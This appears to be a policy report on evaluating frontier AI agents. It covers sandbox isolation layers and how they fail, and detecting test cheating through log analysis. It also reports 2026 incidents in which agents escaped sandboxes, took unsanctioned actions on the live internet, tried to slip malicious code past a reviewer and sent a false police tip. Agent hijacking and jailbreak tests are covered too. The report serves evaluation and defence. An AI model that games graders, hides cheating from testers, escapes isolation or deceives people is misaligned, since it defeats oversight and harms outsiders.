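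Private evaluators can't fully replace published government tests, because developers can limit their access or stop working with them. But Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asks what role government testers still have if the largest companies set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. One role could be to provide an independent check that the public can read, but CAISSI can no longer do this because of the halt.

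The arguments for secrecy justify withholding the details of an attack, and sometimes a score, but not withholding everything indefinitely. Security researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The government could do the same and meanwhile publish the model's name, the subject of the test, the number of items and trials, and the scoring method. For low-risk tests, it could also publish the score and its uncertainty immediately, as NIST already does for AITE. Where publishing even a score would be dangerous, a second institute could confirm it in secret, and the government could announce only that the two results agreed within a margin chosen in advance.

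## Keeping agents isolated and detecting cheating

To reproduce the result of an agent test, a second laboratory needs to recreate the agent's environment as well as have the test's items, code and settings. An agent opens files, runs programs and may visit web pages, and what it finds affects its next steps. A question-and-answer test, by contrast, gives the model the same text every time.

### The live internet or a copy of it

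Testers often give agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, but this makes the test hard to repeat. Between two runs, someone may delete a page that the agent needs or publish the solution to a task. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

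Agents can also change the internet. In a UK AISI test in July 2026, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. The earlier run had therefore changed the conditions for later ones, so the usual standard error formulas, which assume independent trials, did not apply.

A simulated internet stays the same, and one laboratory can give an exact copy to another. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has built an "offline world" of stored web pages for its agents and considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. But an agent may fail in a simulation only because nobody stored the page or program it needed. Any test answers among the stored pages would also inflate every laboratory's score.

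Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte* describes a compromise in which testers would start with simulated networks, then allow connections to a few approved destinations, and open outside systems to agents only in exceptional cases, with a person approving the riskier actions. A laboratory that followed this plan should report separate scores for each stage, because giving an agent more access changes the test.

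### Layers of isolation

The sandbox in the break-in example was a virtual machine with no internet connection. Testers of more capable agents combine several barriers because any one of them can fail.

| Layer | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | Separates the agent's files and programs from the rest of the computer | A software flaw lets the agent out |
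| Network rules | Allow only listed connections, through a gateway that testers watch | A permitted service gives access to others |
| Credentials | Give the agent only the passwords and keys that its task requires | A key also works outside the test |
| Monitoring | Records the agent's actions and raises an alarm | The alarm comes too late, or the agent tampers with the records |
| Stop procedure | Ends the run and disconnects the machine | Nobody has authority to use it, or they hesitate |

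A container shares the core of the host computer's operating system, while a virtual machine runs its own, which usually isolates the agent better but uses more computing power. Neither is completely reliable. OpenAI had AI agents search its own training environments for weaknesses, and the agents found flaws that let them escape from virtual machines. They also found vulnerabilities in almost every one of the few services the company had kept connected for purposes such as logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

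Isolation settings, such as whether agents may download software, can affect scores too, so they belong in the protocol along with prompts and budgets.

### Scoring without solving the task

Under CAISI's definition, an agent cheats when it scores on a task without solving it the way the testers intended. In the break-in test, it might find the file with the correct address and never look at the login records. Because the definition depends on the testers' intent, an agent can cheat without breaking a written rule, and testers do not have to work out whether it "knew" that a shortcut was wrong.

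In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool to search the logs of its past evaluations, and NIST published the results. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, where a model gets information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the automated scoring.

| Test | What some agents did | Type | Share of logs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
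| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks that their code had to pass | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (hacking) | Crashed the target server instead of using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

The first three rates are too small to affect an average score much. The last could change a ranking, especially if one model did most of the cheating, because a model that followed the intended route would look worse by comparison.

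UK AISI found much higher rates of cheating in its 2026 hacking tests, but it counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. All five models it tested tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score and, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

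It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests and found that the more capable ones generally cheated more often. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear trend and suggests that the details of a model's training matter more. The tests also differed, since the impossible tasks in the first study couldn't be solved honestly.

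Testers have to examine a model's actions to detect cheating, because asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable. In UK AISI's experiments, models often failed to mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Testers can also prevent some cheating by closing loopholes and stating in the prompt which tools and sources are allowed.

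### One model, three estimates

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can affect a model's measured performance. METR gives models programming tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and estimates the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways.

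| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

A simpler example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose an agent attempts a long task 20 times, solving it honestly in 4 runs, cheating successfully in 10 and failing in 6. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating runs count as failures, 40% if the testers leave them out (4 of the remaining 10), and 70% if they count as successes. Only the last figure would put the task within the model's 50% horizon.

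Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have found an honest solution if the shortcut had not existed. Counting it as success measures the ability to find loopholes as well as to program. Excluding the runs makes the model look too good if it cheats mainly when it would otherwise fail. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

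METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It instead used the general trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so another laboratory with a different scaffold might find less cheating and a narrower spread.

A testbed should choose its rule before the test and also report the other two results. If the results differ as much as they did here, the best remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

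### How to find cheating in the logs

These calculations depend on knowing which runs involved cheating, and a large test produces more text than anyone can read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff from UK AISI, CAISI and METR, describes how to combine human reading with automated searches. Its worked example is a search for refusals in hacking tests, but testers can use the same steps to find cheating.

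Testers first state what they want to find out and collect the logs in a database. In the example, models had done unexpectedly badly, and the question was whether something had gone wrong with the test. The logs need to be complete. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that testers need an agent's full instructions to decide whether the agent gamed the task.

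They then read a sample of transcripts. Some should come from runs that look suspicious, such as successes after very few steps, or hard tasks solved by a model that failed easier ones. In the example, reading transcripts showed that agents sometimes called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

The next task is to define the behaviour precisely enough for a program or a model to find it. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals because models phrased them differently. The researchers therefore defined four categories, from a genuine attempt to a persistent refusal, and had a language model use them to classify whole transcripts. When they first tried this scanner on ten transcripts, it sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so they clarified the prompt. A scanner that looks for cheating should also receive the intended solution, so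 that it can recognise a shortcut.

People then label a sample of the same transcripts, preferably without seeing the scanner's answers. The sample must include transcripts in which the scanner found nothing, so that people can find what it missed. In the example, the scanner's category was correct in 99% of 400 cases.

That figure is probably too optimistic for cheating. A single researcher labelled the sample, which is reasonable for refusals because they are fairly easy to recognise, but subtle cheating is harder for scanners to detect than obvious cheating. The researchers changed a definition after reviewing the errors and then retested the scanner on the same sample, so the second comparison was not independent. The paper also names two different models as the scanner, so a second laboratory would not know which to use.

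The last step is to use the results, for instance by rerunning affected items. Dubois and colleagues do not give a formula for correcting a score, but a simple correction is possible. Suppose a model succeeds in 600 of 1,000 trials. The scanner flags 50 of the successes, and people confirm cheating in 40 of them. They also check a random 110 of the 550 unflagged successes and find 2 more cases, which suggests about 10 in all 550. If cheating counts as failure, the corrected score is

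(600 − 40 − 10) / 1,000 = 55%

The number of missed cases is uncertain. With 2 cases in 110, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.5% to 6.4%, or about 3 to 35 of the unflagged successes. The corrected score could therefore be from 52.5% to 55.7%, before the testers allow for other sources of error.

Newer software such as *Transect* (2026) uses ordinary code to extract facts about a run, including the number of tokens and any human intervention, and uses language models only to classify behaviour. Two laboratories with the same logs should extract identical facts, so they can concentrate on checking the classifications.

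### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them 122 times in total. To measure the models' full abilities, testers left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

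In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of real-world harm but states that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

The institute had given the agents internet access, so none of them broke out of the sandbox. Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught it earlier. A mistake in some of the prompts also led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. This may have encouraged them to look elsewhere, but some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

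The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs of Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't indicate general rates, because of the faulty prompts and because some agents used what earlier agents had left behind.

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026). It then resumed most of its testing.

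Developers had similar problems. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get information to help them with a test. In September, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and restarted it on 1 October without internet access. Anthropic told its models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet.

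TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four developers disclosed about 30 cases between July and October, and that about half affected outsiders. Discovery could take much longer than at UK AISI. For example, 72 days passed before anyone noticed that one of Anthropic's models had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

### Ten practices for incidents

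On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They cover near misses as well as "SI control incidents", in which an agent compromises the operator's rules or safeguards by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. ("SI" is the new official term for AI.)

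Two of the ten practices concern preparation and three concern reporting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives many of the details in the table.

| Stage | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, on single-use machines where possible and with a strict list of permitted connections. Test the controls, hold drills, and start only if senior leaders accept the risk. |
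| Detect | Define what each agent may do and watch for anything else. Place decoys that reveal when an agent has gone too far, and test whether the monitors can be fooled. |
| Respond | Shut agents down after unintended activity or a monitoring failure. Isolate affected systems, cancel credentials, find the cause, and preserve the model and its environment as evidence. |
| Recover | Check that monitors, logs, network rules and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. Record any remaining risk. |
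| Report | Inform the people affected, the government and, where appropriate, the public, as early as feasible. |

A strict list of permitted connections would probably have prevented most of what happened in UK AISI's test. It would also have made the test less like a real attack, so the institute now wants detailed network controls that preserve as much realism as possible.

The definition of an incident leaves some cases unclear. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* counts an action as instructed if an adversary caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page. In UK AISI's test, later agents used instructions that an earlier agent had left for them. If the earlier agent counts as an adversary, the later agents' actions might count as instructed and so fall outside the definition. An institute should investigate these actions anyway, since the operator had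 not asked for them.

In TechRadar, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the document is written for laboratories and offers little to the outsiders whose systems agents enter. The executive also argues that monitoring should include the accounts and access keys that agents use, because the systems they enter keep their own records, which agents cannot easily alter. Mitiga may benefit from such advice, but the point about independent records is sound, especially if an agent can tamper with the testbed's logs.

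Investigators often cannot repeat an incident to find out what caused it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a NIST workshop report that lists the variability of AI outputs as one reason. If an agent takes a harmful action in 1 of 122 runs on average, there is a 37% chance that the action would not occur in another 122 runs under identical conditions. A second laboratory that did not observe the action would therefore have only weak evidence that the problem was gone, and it would need the original logs to find out what had happened.

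## Why security vulnerabilities are tested first

Policy texts use "security testing" for two activities with different methods. A vulnerability test examines how someone could attack an AI system. A dangerous-capability test examines how the system could harm others, for example by breaking into a network or helping someone make a weapon.

AI systems have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data that makes the model misbehave later. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent reads. In model theft, someone copies the model's files or sends the model enough queries to build an imitation. A 2025 joint study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that data poisoning may be easier than experts had believed.

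| | Vulnerability test | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The testers | The model |
| Safeguards | On, as customers have them | Usually off |
| Effect of too little effort | The system looks safer than it is | The model looks less capable than it is |
| Response to a bad result | Repair the system | Restrict access or prepare defences |

A jailbreak gets round a model's safety rules by exploiting a weakness in its safeguards. How much harm it does depends on what the model can do without those safeguards.

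Section 401 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft directs agencies to look first for "security vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence systems", but its list includes both kinds of test.

| Item in the list | Kind of test |
|---|---|
| Autonomous offensive cyber capabilities | Dangerous capability |
| Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI software "and beyond" | Vulnerability, possibly including software unrelated to AI |
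| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, infrastructure and energy threats | Mostly dangerous capability, though an attack on an AI system that helps to run a power grid would also fit |
| Other capabilities that officials consider necessary | Either |

Section 102 of the same draft, on CAISI's duties, has separate clauses for protecting AI systems from cyberattacks and for people who use AI to develop weapons. Section 401 could easily make the same distinction. As it stands, an agency could spend its whole budget testing whether models can hack and never check whether an agent that reads citizens' emails is easy to hijack.

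### The case for the priority

Supporters of testing security vulnerabilities first can argue that the harm can be severe, that companies lack the secret knowledge to test for it, and that developers can fix problems that testers find early.

AI-assisted cyberattacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An attack with a biological weapon could do far more harm.

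Severity alone is a poor guide to what should be tested first, because a smaller harm that happens every day can add up to more than a severe but rare one. A program that wrongly rejects benefit claims can do damage without an attacker. Section 401's list does not mention reliability, privacy or discrimination. Officials may add other "capabilities", but that term hardly covers a tendency to treat one group of claimants worse. A test for hijacking also protects the privacy of users whose files an agent could leak, but it would not reveal that a company collects more personal data than it needs.

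A small programme may never move beyond testing security vulnerabilities, although supporters could reply that the priority only determines what comes first and that section 102 would have CAISI work with industry on reliability. Reserving part of the budget for the neglected subjects would solve this while still putting security first.

Governments' secret knowledge is a convincing reason for them to test AI systems for nuclear weapons risks, as an earlier section explained, but a much less convincing one for hijacking. CAISI built its hijacking tests on public software from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Secret knowledge matters more for hacking tests than for hijacking tests, but less than for nuclear ones. A private company, SpecterOps, helped UK AISI build its hardest simulated network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security design.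 Agencies such as the NSA may also know which weaknesses foreign states exploit. For hijacking, a better reason to involve the government is that companies have little incentive to publicise weaknesses in their own products.

UK test results give some support to the hope that vulnerabilities can be repaired early. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. With GPT-5.5, they needed six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration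 problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. A schedule for testing before release must therefore also leave time to test the repairs.

Developers cannot repair a dangerous capability in the same way, because the skills that help an attacker find a flaw also help a defender. They can limit who uses the model, but only until they publish its files. UK AISI estimates that open models reach the hacking ability of the best closed ones four to seven months later. Testing a closed model's hacking ability early is therefore useful even if nobody can fix what the testers find, because it can give defenders a few months' warning before anyone can download a similar model.

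### How to rank the candidates

A testbed can't examine everything, so it needs a way to compare candidates for testing. For each one, it could estimate the harm from a single incident (severity), the chance that one case leads to an incident (likelihood), the number of cases a year (exposure), and the share of the harm that a repair would prevent (ease of repair). Multiplying these estimates gives the harm that testing and repair could prevent each year.

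| Candidate | Severity | Likelihood | Exposure, cases a year | Preventable share | Avoidable harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits program wrongly rejects claims from one group | $2,000 | 3% | 200,000 | 90% | $10.8 million |
| Hijacked agent runs a malicious program | $200,000 | 50% | 100 | 80% | $8 million |
| Chatbot helps someone to cause a pandemic | $1 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 50% | $5 million |
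| Hijacked agent steals files for ransom | $500,000 | 5% | 100 | 80% | $2 million |
| Hijacked agent sends a harmless email to a stranger | $10 | 90% | 10,000 | 80% | $0.07 million |

The attack that succeeds most often ranks last because it does so little damage. Discrimination ranks first even though each incident costs little, and a list limited to security would leave it out. Scoring each column from 1 to 5 would be simpler, but it would shrink the difference between $10 and $1 trillion to a factor of five.

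The pandemic row depends on a likelihood that nobody knows. If it were ten times higher, the avoidable harm would be $50 million and the row would rank first, and if it were ten times lower, the row would rank fourth. A test that gave a narrower estimate of this likelihood could change the agency's plans, whereas another test of harmless emails would not. The best argument for testing weapons risks early may therefore be that they are so uncertain and that few organisations can study them. This argument holds only if the test reduces the uncertainty, which accuracy scores such as DualChem's can do only indirectly.

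An open model that anyone can download would score close to zero on ease of repair, because nobody can recall it. Testing it could still be worthwhile if companies strengthened their networks in response to the results, so the estimate of ease of repair should include harm that a warning would prevent.

### Testing how easily AI systems can be attacked

In April 2026, the Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which tests for vulnerabilities in models that help plan and run energy systems. Electric utilities, grid operators, technology vendors and researchers can upload a model and choose from various simulated attacks. The testbed then estimates how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence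 Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users can see which models are most robust "and by what margin".

If vendors can test repeatedly, however, they may tune their models to the testbed's attacks and remain vulnerable to others. The laboratory could keep some attacks hidden for a final test, as other testbeds do with questions. The launch announcement gives no results, so it does not show how well the platform's scores predict resistance to new attacks.

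CAISI's hijacking tests show how large that problem can be. In each scenario, an agent gets an ordinary task, such as dealing with a user's emails, and finds malicious instructions in the data. The attack counts as a success if the agent carries them out. CAISI used AgentDojo, the software from ETH Zurich, which simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. CAISI added tasks in which the agent runs an untrusted program, sends out all of a user's cloud files, or writes personalised phishing emails.

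The agents used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest known attack succeeded in only 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had held back. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the target.

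A laboratory that had used only the old attacks would have correctly measured an improvement but badly misjudged how safe the agent was. Averages across tasks can also mislead. The average success rate was 57% across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than most, but a single success would be far more serious. Running a malicious program had both a high success rate and severe consequences, so it would be the obvious first fix.

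CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, published its extended test code as *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Other laboratories can therefore rerun the scenarios, but newer models may do better only because developers have trained them to resist published attacks. The percentages come from tests of a model that is now two years old and should not be applied to current agents.

### UK AISI's simulated networks

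UK AISI's best-known test of hacking ability is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack to take it over, using up to 100 million tokens. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Average steps completed |
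|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 22 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 | – |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |
| July | Most capable US models | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

The April figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, and the May figures are from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). No model had completed the attack before Mythos Preview. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

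Ten attempts are too few to rank models by complete attacks. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, and from 31% to 83% for six. These intervals overlap, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may have been equally good. Small corrections also matter with so few attempts, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives two successes for GPT-5.5, not three. The average number of steps uses more information from each attempt, because a model that stops at step 31 gets more credit than one that stops at step 5.

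Success rates also depend on the token budget. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, whereas the weaker models in the Network's joint exercise had stopped improving before 1 million.

If a model gets stuck at an early step, a test can't measure its ability at later ones. "Cooling Tower", a second simulation, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office network and never reached the control equipment, so the test did not show whether it could attack that equipment. In May, the newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

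The Last Ones has a planted route to success and no defenders, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger protections and no planted route. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest attempt took five hours. The median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

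GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Success rates no longer distinguish the two newer models, but time and cost still do. "Completed run" needs an explanation because a run interrupted by a technical fault is different from one that used up its budget.

The institute calls these results a floor because better software or human guidance could improve them. But several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team responded to alarms, and one Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services earlier than intended. A second laboratory that corrected this mistake might get a lower score.

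The NCSC warns that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But it considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. This is reasonable because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, though they also have users, old equipment and cloud services that the simulation lacks.

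### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's tests of Chinese models go well beyond security, covering subjects such as censorship and market share that may interest policymakers. Its 2025 study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's were behind in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* cites an earlier finding that DeepSeek's models were also easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malicious software and giving away login details. For another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST reported heavy censorship in Chinese and few downloads.

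In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks that it had committed to in advance. They covered hacking, programming, science, reasoning and mathematics. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud computers with the developer's recommended settings. To rule out setup mistakes, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, the set of science questions that NIST used in its statistical study.

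CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's benchmark scores suggested a gap of about two months. The gap was much larger on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 81% | 74% |
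| PortBench (hidden programming tasks) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking tasks) | 71% | 32% |

V4 Pro may have seen some public questions in training, or the hidden tasks may require skills it is weaker at. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. CAISI also estimated the 32% for hacking statistically from a subset of the tasks, so it is less reliable than a result from the full test.

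The disagreement with DeepSeek is smaller than CAISI's comparison suggests. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government has a political interest in the result, which makes outside checks valuable. Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests, but PortBench, which shows one of the largest gaps, is not public.

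*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the model's files. It appeared about six weeks after reports that CAISI had stopped publishing, so it was an exception to the reported halt. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

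The two institutes had switched off the safeguards of the closed American models for these tests, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to the models' abilities, but not to what ordinary users could get from the public versions. The institutes published a single set of results, so readers cannot tell how closely two laboratories' results would agree.

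### Nuclear and biological tests

In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration's red-teaming covers nuclear weapons, but the arrangements for classified tests are only partly public. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies take part in the government's hacking tests (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Federal agencies also face a lawsuit amid allegations that the testing framework could conceal corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

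For nuclear weapons, two national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, could confirm each other's results in secret. Both design American nuclear weapons, so both have people with the necessary knowledge and clearance. Each could write its own questions for the same model.

In published work on biology, UK AISI had found by late 2025 that AI systems outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. In October 2026, it examined open protein models, which resemble the biological models that agencies are asked to consider under section 401. Removing dangerous material from the training data was effective, but further training might restore the missing abilities. A test of the model as released could therefore miss abilities that a skilled user could restore.

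### Why another laboratory may not find the same weakness

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At 2% per attempt, 50 attempts succeed at least once about 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

| Attempts | Chance of success at 2% per attempt | Chance of success at 0.5% per attempt |
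|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% |

If a repair reduces an attack's success rate from 2% to 0.5%, an attacker needs about four times as many attempts to succeed, which may not be much of a deterrent if attempts take little time or money. A low success rate also makes a finding hard to confirm. A second laboratory that made 50 attempts with an attack that succeeds 2% of the time would have a 36% chance of seeing no successes. It would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

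The formula can mislead if testers apply it to an average. When CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, nearly all would have succeeded at least once. Even a 10% chance per attempt gives a 93% chance of success in 25 attempts, so the attacks that still failed probably had almost no chance. Testers should report results for each scenario, because an average of 2% could mean that every scenario is slightly vulnerable, or that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 50 and never in the rest.

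Attackers also adapt to the system, and developers fix the vulnerabilities that testers report. An attack that worked in March may fail in June because the developer has blocked it, but this does not make the March result wrong. A second laboratory should test whether the old attack still works and, separately, whether a team with similar resources can find a new one. The second test is a better guide to security because a real attacker would keep trying after the first failure.

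UK AISI measures how many hours its testers need to find a jailbreak. This measure is useful, but it depends on who does the attacking. The testers may have become more skilled between model generations, and another team might be faster or slower. Automated attacks reduce this problem because two laboratories can run the same program. UK AISI introduced such a program for jailbreaks in February 2026. A person might still succeed where the program fails, so its results can understate the danger.

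Laboratories can't always publish the details needed to repeat a test, because those details could help criminals. They can instead share the attack confidentially with a second institute and publish the test conditions. A report should specify at least five conditions.

| Condition | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | The testers' experience, and whether they used standard attacks or adapted them to the system |
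| Attempts | The number for each scenario, and whether one success is enough |
| Time | Working hours, computing budget and any deadline |
| Access | What the attacker knows and controls at the start, including unintended advantages |
| Safeguards | Which protections were on, in which version, and whether anyone monitored the attack |

For example, a report might state that two experienced testers had 40 hours and 50 attempts for each of 20 scenarios, could use only the public version of an agent with all its safeguards on, and succeeded at least once in 12 scenarios. A second laboratory could give its own two testers the same conditions without showing them the original attacks. If they succeeded in 11 scenarios, the result would support the first laboratory's estimate of how vulnerable the agent is, even if they found entirely different weaknesses.

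## Public competitions as a source of tests

A fixed set of attacks soon becomes outdated, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed. Public competitions are one way to keep finding new attacks, and some also give testbeds tools or comparable scores. In contests to break AI systems, such as red-teaming events or hackathons, participants find new attacks by looking for weaknesses. In other contests, teams build software that finds or repairs flaws, which a testbed can then use. In measurement campaigns, all entrants take the same test, so their scores can be compared.

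### Breaking agents for prizes

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest in which members of the public attacked AI agents. UK AISI sponsored it together with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan and UK AISI, describes the contest's rules and results. The contest included 22 models and 44 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent had simulated tools and a set of rules, and participants tried to make it break a particular rule, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They could attack through the chat or hide instructions in material the agent would read.

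Gray Swan released the scenarios in four weekly waves and hid the models' names. An AI system judged the attacks first, and government experts could review appeals. The $171,800 prize fund rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model.

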